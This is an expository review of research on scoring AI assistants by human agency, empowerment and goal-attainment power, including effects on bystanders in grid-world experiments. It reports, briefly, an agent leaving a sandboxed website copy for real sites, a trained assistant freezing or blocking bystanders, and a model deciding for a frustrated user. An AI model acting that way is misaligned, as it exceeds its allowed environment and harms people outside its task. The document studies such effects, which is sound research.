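Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. Drawing on philosophy and social science, they chose six behaviours that they believe support it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible user messages for each behaviour and rated their quality, and an automatic procedure cut these to a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, judged the responses. The table gives the average scores of 25 models, the newest being GPT-5 and others from around the same time.

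| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an odd preference, such as one for palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim without being asked to | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
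| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Each response starts with 10 points, and o3 deducts points for faults. In one test, a student asks for guidance, rather than a direct explanation, in working out why a statistic keeps falling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and kept all 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer. It lost 7 points for giving a complete solution, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for giving no direction for further learning, so it scored zero.

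Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. xAI's models scored 52.0% on avoiding value manipulation but 17.8% on deferring decisions, where Anthropic's scored 59.5%. Sturgeon and colleagues observe that xAI's models did well on behaviours that fit with following instructions and badly on those that require resisting them. The benchmark therefore includes two ideas of autonomy that can conflict. One requires the assistant to do what people ask, while the other sometimes requires it to refuse so that they keep making their own decisions.

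Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) collected criteria more widely for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They invited submissions from experts and adapted existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 turned this material into draft criteria, which the researchers reviewed. The final set has 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks and covers agency, health, privacy, relationships and many other topics. HumanAgencyBench is one of the 26, so the two projects are not independent.

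In each test, Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user for up to six turns, with instructions to draw out a failure, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges the conversation. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the assistants did what the criteria call for in 68.7% of tests of helpful behaviour, and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the other tests. The figures were 56.0% and 43.9% for agency and purpose, and 45.9% and 16.3% for learning. Because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, these figures don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

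One failure involved a user choosing between a stable but stagnant job and an offer elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested ways of weighing them up. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told them to turn down the offer. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe this as the model making the decision for the user. But a real person who repeatedly asks for a straight answer, gets one and remains free to ignore it has arguably lost no control. The case for marking the model down is that a stressed person may defer to advice that sounds more certain than it should, and the model later described its answer as too certain. Which view is right depends on what the person does next, which the test doesn't include.

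### Whose view of autonomy?

Both teams checked the AI judges against people. For HumanAgencyBench, 468 online workers assessed 900 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the workers' average score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for an individual worker's agreement with the average of the others. The workers had materials much like the judge's, so this mainly shows that o3 applies the rubric much as people do, though the workers might still have disagreed with the rubric itself.

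The ImpactBench team asked 19 outside experts whether its examples adequately tested the criteria. The experts considered the examples adequate in 20 of 33 assessments, inadequate in three, and were unsure in ten. On four criteria that several experts assessed, the AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, but pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. The experts agreed least about whether an assistant had properly supported learning.

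A rubric for agency measures whether an assistant behaves in ways that its designers think support autonomy. Sturgeon and colleagues largely accept this. They say that any list of behaviours will fail to match some people's idea of agency, that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, and that some people would want a chatbot to agree to be their companion. They call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and warn against treating it as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They still think these behaviours are worth measuring, because the results can inform arguments about which ones are desirable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise say that passing a test of agency support does not show that users become more autonomous.

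This is a reasonable defence of publishing the scores, as long as readers look at individual behaviours as well as the total, but it is a much weaker defence of using the total to choose an assistant. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant can only suggest code, so it never asks clarifying questions and would presumably score zero on the first behaviour in HumanAgencyBench. It would do better on leaving decisions to the user, because it learns in training to stop when the next step is hard to predict. Whether it supports agency overall depends on how much weight each behaviour gets, and the person using it might weight them differently from the researchers.

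### Testing people without the assistant

To find out whether the behaviours in these rubrics help people, researchers could measure what happens to them afterwards. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education. Students could work with an assistant that scores either high or low on encouraging learning, and then take a test alone. If both groups did equally well, the score would be a poor guide to learning.

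Most studies of assistance described so far do not measure what people can do unaided. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, argue that measures of task success miss this by design, because AI can improve a document while leaving its author with less understanding of it. Ellis and colleagues had programmers work without an assistant only at the start. It would have been easy to add a new problem for them to solve alone at the end, though a single afternoon is probably too short for much skill to develop or fade.

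How much unaided ability matters depends on the person. It matters a great deal to a student with an exam next month. But a man who cannot use his arms will not learn to pour his own water by practising with a robot, and he may care much more about whether the robot pours when he wants it to. An evaluator who gives unaided ability the same weight for both will misjudge the assistant for at least one of them.

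## Scoring an assistant by how much ability the human has

An evaluator could score an assistant by the human's empowerment, which is what ability-based assistance aims to increase. The evaluator would then not have to choose test goals or weigh success against effort and autonomy. If people have 3 bits of empowerment with one assistant and 2 bits with another, the first assistant scores higher, whatever those people want.

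Scoring an assistant by how much ability the human has means that nobody has to write tasks or decide what counts as success, so the evaluator can't leave out a goal by mistake. The evaluator could compute the score from ordinary use instead of a staged test, and could compute it for bystanders too. Some theory also supports this method. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward. They assume that the human can eventually reach every state, chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and is equally likely to value every state. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, as it is in Ji and colleagues' similar proof.

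The score is also the training objective. If Myers and colleagues had scored their assistant by the effective empowerment they trained it to maximise, beating a goal-inference assistant would have shown that the training worked, but not that anyone was better off. Even if empowerment is the wrong thing to maximise, the assistant that maximises it most gets the top score. Using a different estimator in the test would help catch an assistant that had learned to exploit errors in the training estimator, but it wouldn't show that empowerment was the right target.

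The score therefore needs other support. Researchers have checked whether people or programs with more empowerment also do better at tasks. This check requires tasks and rewards, but later evaluators could do without them if empowerment and task performance agreed closely enough.

### Does more influence mean more success?

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) proposed a score of this kind for interfaces that turn a person's commands, such as eye movements or key presses, into actions. The score measures how much information a command gives about the situation in which it was given and about the change that followed. The second part is close to empowerment, but it isn't enough on its own. If someone randomly rearranges the letters on a keyboard, each key still types exactly one character, so the keys carry as much information about the text as before, although typing is much harder.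 Reddy and colleagues therefore added the first part, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the score on more than 540,000 time steps of people typing, steering a simulated robot arm and playing Lunar Lander. The rank correlation between the score and people's task reward (1 if both give the same order, 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.43. In one set of Lunar Lander games, though, it was at first strongly negative. The copilot in those games prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, so the commands had little effect on the next moment but more effect on how the game ended. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured how much the commands revealed about the end of the game instead of the next moment. They knew to make this change because they had the rewards. They call the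 need to choose a time scale the main limit on the method's generality, since it requires knowing how soon users want their commands to take effect.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, ran a similar comparison with agents in place of people. An agent here is a language model that acts step by step, for instance by clicking links on a website. The researchers estimated each agent's effective empowerment with no assistant involved. Their method, EELMA, turns the text that an agent sees and the actions it takes into lists of numbers. As in Myers and colleagues' method, neural networks estimate how much knowing an action improves a prediction of the future. In two small text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

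In these games, empowerment and reward tended to rise and fall together when the researchers changed an agent's model, memory or instructions. The results were more mixed on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic tasks on copies of websites, where Song and colleagues tested four models in four domains. In three domains, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, an online shop, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the agents could navigate the shop easily but were bad at reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39. For simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was, it was at most 0.16.

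The reward in these comparisons is lower when a success takes more steps. Success rates alone can lead to different conclusions, as they do for three OpenAI models on the copy of Reddit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

o3, the model with the highest success rate, completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had about the same empowerment. A developer choosing between them by empowerment would have had no reason to pick o3.

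Two other failures have clearer causes. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the copy and went to real websites, where its clicks greatly affected what it saw but did nothing for the task. The other failure came from tests of three sizes of Qwen model on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. On the retail tasks, smaller models had more empowerment than larger ones because they kept making up invalid commands, and the varied error messages counted as influence. All three models succeeded on only 3% to 7% of these tasks. On the airline tasks, where they succeeded on 28% to 34%, empowerment ranked them correctly.

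Song and colleagues recommend using empowerment to supplement measures of task success. It may be most useful for finding moments that deserve a closer look. In one test, an agent had to find and enter a username and password to reach a shop's administration pages. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent entered valid details and −0.09 bits when it entered invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so only the comparison means much. An evaluator could look for similar jumps and drops in a person's empowerment to find where an assistant gave the person access to something or locked them out. But the agents in the study worked alone, so it provides no direct evidence that an assistant that raises a person's empowerment also helps them succeed.

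### Power as the ability to attain goals

Instead of counting influence of every kind, an evaluator can count the goals that a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham designed a measure like this as part of an objective for robots, but it can also serve as a test score. They begin with C(s, g), the person's capability to attain a goal g from a state s:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
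- C(s, g) = 0 if the goal doesn't hold and nothing more can happen.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what that state might be.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach. Suppose someone needs two steps to reach the kitchen, and the second step works 80% of the time with no chance to try again. If γ is 0.99, the person's capability to reach the kitchen is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.78.

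The person's individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in the goal family:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over every goal g in the goal family.

Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of individual power. The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters. If ζ is 1, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit, and so does a person who can attain any of four goals half the time. If ζ is 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has 0.

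Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, such as that all goals count equally and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't fix its value. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly because of a symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, individual power is log₂ k. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, setting ζ to 2 makes individual power −log₂ k.

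To compute individual power, an evaluator needs a goal family, a model of how the person would pursue each goal, and knowledge of how the world responds. The evaluator does not need to know the person's actual goal, because each capability describes what would happen if the person pursued a given goal. Individual power is easy to compute for a simulated partner, because the evaluator can give it each goal in turn and count successes. With real people, the evaluator has to assign goals or rely on a model of their behaviour, and errors in that model can make the score inaccurate.

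Modelling behaviour does let the score allow for mistakes, though. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a menu on which each option leads to a different goal. Suppose the person picks the right one of two options 88% of the time (a β of 2 in the paper's model of human choice). With ζ at 2, individual power is 0.63 bits for two options and 1.09 bits for six, but only 0.65 bits for 20, because the person then picks the right option just 28% of the time. Empowerment assumes the best possible use of the menu, so it keeps rising, from 1 bit for two options to 4.3 bits for 20.

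Asking for confirmation can raise individual power for the same reason. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to take one of two actions but makes a mistake 10% of the time. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability to get the right action is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation first. Asking a second time lowers the capability slightly because of the delay.

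If ζ were 1 and there were no discount, individual power would rank assistants exactly as an equally weighted average of success rates does. A higher exponent can change the ranking. In the earlier example, people attain each of four goals 70% of the time with the first assistant. With the second, they always attain two of the goals and attain the other two 20% of the time. The first has the better average with equal weights, but with ζ at 2, individual power is 0.97 bits with the first and 1.06 bits with the second. People differ on whether they would rather have two certain goals or four likely ones, and an evaluator who sets ζ makes that choice for all of them.

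Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen or manipulated family of goals can distort the measure, for example by including many variations of one goal and only one version of another. They consider making every possible state a goal instead. This would remove the need for a separate list of goals, but someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

### From attaining goals to empowerment

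Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. If there are four goals and the observer initially thinks them equally likely, goal revelation is at most 2 bits, and it reaches that maximum if events always identify the goal.

They prove that

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

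The first step assumes that no course of events attains two goals, and that the person hasn't attained any goal at the start. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by looking at which one they attained, and the guess will usually be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information. With ζ at 1 and no discount, this minimum is

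log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

where N is the number of goals, e is the average probability of failing to attain a goal, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability. If people attain each of four goals 90% of the time, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or about 1.37 bits. If they do no better than an observer guessing at random would, the floor is zero.

A goal affects the world only through what the person does, so events can't contain more information about the goal than the person's actions carry into them. Empowerment is the most information that any way of behaving could carry into events, so it is at least as much as the person's actual behaviour carries.

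If people can reliably attain many different goals, they must have a good deal of empowerment. But high empowerment doesn't imply that they can attain those goals, because empowerment can be high even when goal revelation is zero. Goal revelation can also be high when people attain nothing.

Low empowerment can still serve as a warning. Under the same assumptions, someone with 0.5 bits of empowerment can succeed at most about 65% of the time, averaged over four goals, so an accurate measurement that low would be enough to reject an assistant that is claimed to do better. But EELMA builds its estimates from lower bounds, so a low figure may only mean that the estimator is poor. Low goal revelation is also hard to interpret, because it may have nothing to do with the assistant. If a hundred goals lead a person to behave in only two different ways, events can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal.

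### Nine bits of empowerment and no goals

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' first counterexample, a board of seven switches responds only while the robot blocks the person's goals. The person starts in a hub and has three moves. The goals are the four rooms around the hub.

If the switches respond, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each move, which gives eight distinguishable options. Trying to enter a room has no effect, so it counts as doing nothing. Three moves allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the rooms are accessible, the person can enter one of the four rooms at the first, second or third move, or stay in the hub throughout. This allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits.

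| What the robot enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Probability of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An evaluator who scored robots by empowerment would choose the one that keeps the person out of every room. Counting only final states gives the same ranking, because the switches have 64 possible arrangements (6 bits) and the person has five possible positions (2.3 bits). Even with only two switches, the board allows 27 histories, and adding switches widens the gap without limit.

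Effective empowerment does better here, as long as the person keeps trying to enter rooms. These attempts carry 2 bits of information when the rooms are accessible, but none when only the switches respond, because the attempts then change nothing. But a person with nothing else to do may well start flipping switches, which would raise effective empowerment without bringing the person closer to any room.

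One objection is that somebody might enjoy flipping switches. If so, the goal family is wrong, and an evaluator who adds arrangements of the switches to it, or makes every state a goal, will find that the board gives people a lot of individual power. The board is worthless only if the four rooms are all that people might want, so an evaluator can't show that it is worthless without a view about what people want, which may amount to specifying a reward.

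### Delivering the wrong goal

Goal revelation gives the right answer about the switches but fails for a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. Each button delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. An observer learns which drink the person wanted, which is 1 bit, if a drink comes out, and learns nothing if none does. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits on average.

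Now suppose a technician has swapped the wires, so the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. If the two buttons are the person's only options, empowerment is also 0.9 bits with either machine, because each button still has its own effect. But a person who presses the button for the drink they want gets it 90% of the time from the first machine and never from the second. This is the scrambled interface of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, with drinks as the goals.

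Swapping the wires relabels the goals. It changes which outcome follows when the person pursues each goal, but not the outcomes themselves or how likely they are overall. Any score that is unchanged by relabelling must therefore be the same for both machines. Since the person succeeds 90% of the time with one machine and 0% with the other, no value of such a score can guarantee any success. This applies to goal revelation, empowerment and effective empowerment, but not to individual power, which depends on whether pursuing tea produces tea.

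The example assumes that people keep pressing the same button. Most would try the other one after a wrong drink or two, and the swapped machine would then be nearly as good as the original. Something similar happened when Reddy and colleagues had 12 people steer a cursor with a mouse whose movements were rotated by a program. The program searched for the angle with the highest information score, without knowing where people wanted the cursor to go. It tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which people find easy to get used to. The score was a good guide here, as its rank correlation with how close people kept the cursor to their targets was 0.87.

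A swap that people can easily learn is therefore a minor problem. A machine that swapped its wires at random before every drink would score low, because its buttons would carry no information about which drink came out. The worrying cases are consistent mistakes that people don't notice or can't get around in time. For example, an assistant might reliably book the cheaper flight for travellers who want the shorter one, and vice versa. Someone who uses it twice a year may never learn to ask for the opposite.

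### How often the scores disagree

Since both counterexamples are artificial, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with 50 states. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain the goal they were pursuing.

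The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of worlds, and the state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor from attainment in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the top state only 2% of the time, so the scores have a lot in common, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. Kendall's τ between empowerment and the floor averaged 0.58, so for a random pair of states, the one with more empowerment is also the one where people attain more goals about 79% of the time. An evaluator who couldn't measure attainment would learn something from empowerment, but would get about one comparison in five wrong.

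These worlds were also unusually favourable. Every outcome was a goal, so people had nothing like the switches to influence pointlessly, and pursuing a goal never led to a systematic swap. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. The average τ between goal revelation and the floor was 0.69 with four actions and three goals, and 0.56 with 12 actions and eight goals. A real home or office has many more possible outcomes, most of which interest no one.

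### What interaction logs can show

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on goal revelation that an evaluator could compute from logs of real use, even if one course of events can attain several goals. The evaluator divides the log into stretches, each with one pursued goal, and computes two numbers. P is the share of stretches in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. K is the average number of goals attained per stretch, whether the person was pursuing them or not. With N goals in the family, q = K/N is how often a stretch would attain a goal picked at random. Goal revelation is then at least

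P · log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a log covers ten household goals and each stretch attains two of them on average, so q is 0.2. If people attain the goal they are pursuing in 80% of stretches, goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits, out of a possible 3.3. If they attain it in only 20%, which is no better than chance, the lower bound is zero.

The floor also rises when people do worse than chance, so evaluators shouldn't report it alone. The working drinks machine has a P of 0.9 and a q of 0.45, which gives a floor of 0.65 bits. The swapped machine has a P of 0 and the same q, which gives 0.86 bits, so ranking by the floor would put the swapped machine first. Checking whether P is above or below q avoids this mistake, and most readers would probably learn more from P and q than from the floor.

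The formula assumes that people pursue every goal in the family equally often, and its result depends on where the evaluator divides the log. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the formula to monitor systems in use, but advise against training on it because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

The evaluator also needs labels for every stretch showing which goals the person attained and which goal they were pursuing. A program can label the attained goals if the goals are defined precisely, such as a parcel being inside the house by noon. The goal being pursued is harder to label because a log of what someone did often doesn't record what they wanted, so the evaluator may have to ask them. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations with AI assistants, recommends interviewing users and following them over several sessions, which could help to identify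 what they wanted.

It would be much cheaper to leave out the second kind of label and use only records of what people did and what happened next. But a score from these records would be the same even if every goal led to the wrong outcome, so it couldn't show that people get what they pursue. To show that, an evaluator would need to add an assumption about behaviour, for instance that people who get the wrong result tend to try again.

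## Effects on people the assistant is not helping

All the scores described so far cover only the person the assistant is helping. But other people usually share the home, the office or the code, and the assistant can make things worse for them without lowering its score.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues showed in *Be Considerate* (2021) that this harm can be large. In their small grid world, two agents each had to make a box in a factory and then leave. The factory had only one key. The first agent learned from a reward equal to its own points plus the second agent's points multiplied by a weight.

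| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent learned to do | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leave with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Return the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An evaluator who looked only at the first agent's points would prefer the version that leaves with the key, which makes the first agent one point better off and the second 90 points worse off. The first agent was working for itself, but an assistant that works for one user has the same incentive. Adding up everyone's points rules out the first row but doesn't distinguish between the other two, which differ only in who has to wait.

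An evaluator who wants to include other people also has to decide which ones. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her team to meet. The evaluator could count the team, everyone else who uses the rooms, or the visitors who end up talking in the corridor. Not every loss should count against the assistant. An assistant that locks the front door at night reduces what a burglar can do, which most users would consider good.

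### Measuring a bystander's loss

The same paper proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing what the bystander wants. It adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with a discount for later steps, and compares two assistants:

Bystander disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant.

If the bystander's total is 40 bits with the reference assistant and 30 with the trained one, disempowerment is 10 bits. The user and the bystander each follow the same rules of behaviour in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant. This bystander doesn't adapt, whereas a real one would probably complain or find a workaround.

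The measure can detect losses that a count of reachable places would miss. If an assistant wheels someone through every room of a house, she still gets to every room but doesn't choose any of them.

The paper also proves a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander, and takes them five more times than the reference assistant would. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits each time, the extra actions add up to a loss of at least 1 bit, and the bystander is worse off overall unless other differences between the assistants make up for it. The proof is little more than addition, but it does show that crowding alone isn't enough to cause disempowerment, because the assistant also has to keep choosing the harmful actions.

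### The Disempower-Grid experiment

To find out how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5×5 grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to their own goals by the shortest path, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Only the assistant can move the boxes that block their way. The user starts boxed in, as in Du and colleagues' gridworld.

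The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to get the user to their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although according to their appendix this assistant observes the user's goal directly. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors.

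| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, without being in the grid | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The two objectives gave significantly different results only in the last two rows. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. With empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

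The researchers conclude that bystander disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but most of these rates are weaker evidence for that than they seem. The paper counts any loss as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that was neither better nor worse for bystanders than the reference could count as disempowering in about half of the layouts by chance. Rates of 43% and 56% are close to that, and rates of 27% and 31% suggest that the bystander usually did better with the trained assistant. Only the 96% rate is clearly alarming. The average loss in bits would have been easier to interpret, since a few severe losses could matter more than many slight ones.

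The researchers suggest that the gap between 27% and 96% comes from how each assistant accounts for the bystander's movements. One assistant's objective is to get the user to a particular goal. A bystander who wanders into the way can interfere with this, and freezing the bystander prevents that. The other assistant computes the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random. That calculation already allows for the bystander's movements, so the assistant has less reason to stop them.

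If this is right, the low rate may be due more to the estimate than to empowerment itself. The simulation has an agent try each possible first move, then lets everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and measures how much the first move affects where that agent ends up. The paper's definition of empowerment instead uses everyone's actual behavior. An assistant that predicted the bystander's real path might find that freezing the bystander gives the user more control. Simulating random moves also affects the bystander's score, because an assistant that is about to block a doorway doesn't lower that score until it gets there.

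The researchers also watched what happened in the layouts with the most disempowerment. In one, the assistant could only push boxes:

1. The assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal.
2. It couldn't pull them back.
3. It moved onto the goal square itself and stayed there for the rest of the episode.
4. The bystander kept trying to reach the goal and couldn't.

This happened with empowerment maximisation but not with goal inference. An assistant trying to help the user reach a goal has less reason to settle on a square that doesn't help them, whereas one that only keeps the user's options open may settle anywhere out of the user's way.

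### Compared with what?

The reference assistant in this experiment chose its actions uniformly at random. The paper describes this as no assistance, but a random assistant still moves boxes, sometimes into the bystander's way and sometimes out of it. In the setting shown in the last row of the table, it presumably also froze the bystander sometimes, which would make a trained assistant look better by comparison.

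Using a different reference could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a bystander has 1 bit of empowerment with no assistant, 0.8 bits with a random one and 0.9 bits with a trained one. The trained assistant increases the bystander's empowerment by 0.1 bits compared with the random one, but reduces it by 0.1 bits compared with no assistant.

The opposite can happen too. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A random assistant would probably move the box sooner or later, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the reference is a random assistant, but as harmless if the reference is no assistant. People disagree about whether failing to free someone is as bad as trapping them, and an evaluator takes a side by choosing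 the reference.

Researchers studying the side effects of AI systems ran into this problem earlier. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If the system is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash, so almost any driving would look good for other road users by comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a different problem with using the starting state as the comparison. The system is blamed for changes it didn't cause, so an assistant would be marked down if its user took the last free chair.

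For someone deciding whether to buy an assistant, the best reference is probably whatever they would use otherwise. An evaluator who doesn't know what that is could report results for several references, including no assistant, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the reference.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

A possible remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this on another 110 layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

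The joint objective also significantly raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's. The paper gives p-values for these changes but not their average sizes, so it is hard to say whether the bystander gained more than the user lost. In the one layout the paper shows in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much the assistant owes each person. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check this choice against. Equal weights become harder to defend as the number of bystanders grows. With nine bystanders, the user would have a tenth of the total weight, and few people would pay for an assistant that gave them so little.

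A sum also ignores how power is distributed. Taking away one person's last bit of empowerment counts as an improvement if another person gains slightly more than one bit, even if the second person already had ten.

### Giving more weight to people with less power

Heitzig and Potham propose a rule that avoids this. It starts from each person's individual power, I, which is based on how many goals that person could attain and how reliably. The power of a group is then

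P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I), summed over everyone who counts.

The parameter ξ is positive and sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1 and people can attain their goals with certainty, the rule takes 1 divided by the number of goals each person can attain and sums the results. Someone with one attainable goal adds 1 to the sum, someone with two adds 1/2, and someone with eight adds 1/8. A smaller sum means more group power, so the people with the fewest attainable goals reduce group power the most.

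The rule can rank two assistants differently from a simple sum:

| | User's power | Bystander's power | Simple sum | Heitzig and Potham's rule, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |
| Assistant 2 | 6 bits | 1 bit | 7 | 0.96 |

A small gain for someone who has 1 bit counts four times as much as the same gain for someone who has 3 bits when ξ is 1, and 16 times as much when ξ is 2.

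Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, which are value judgements rather than mathematical results. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one improves the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Another is that adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. A third, anonymity, means it doesn't matter who has the power, so the user gets no priority over a stranger. That principle is appealing for a city's traffic system, but much less so for a robot that someone has bought to help them get dressed.

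They also leave ξ open. In an earlier version of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) set it to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. No gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can then make up for the loss of that choice. The rule still allows taking one option from someone who has 100 if another person with 100 gets two more, or a person with 200 gets five more.

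The protection weakens when more people benefit. With ξ still at 1, taking away one person's last choice is acceptable if two others go from 1 bit each to more than 2 bits each. To rule this out for any gain to a million people who start at 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 20. The rule would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. Some people would welcome that and others would find it absurd, and experiments could not settle the disagreement.

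Other rules are just as easy to write down. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. If the agent maximises the average outcome, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximises the worst outcome, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it only tries to avoid making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it found it.

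Giving one bystander more weight can also harm another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example in which an agent and Bob want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. If the agent gives her no weight, it tramples the flowers. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces Bob to walk around too.

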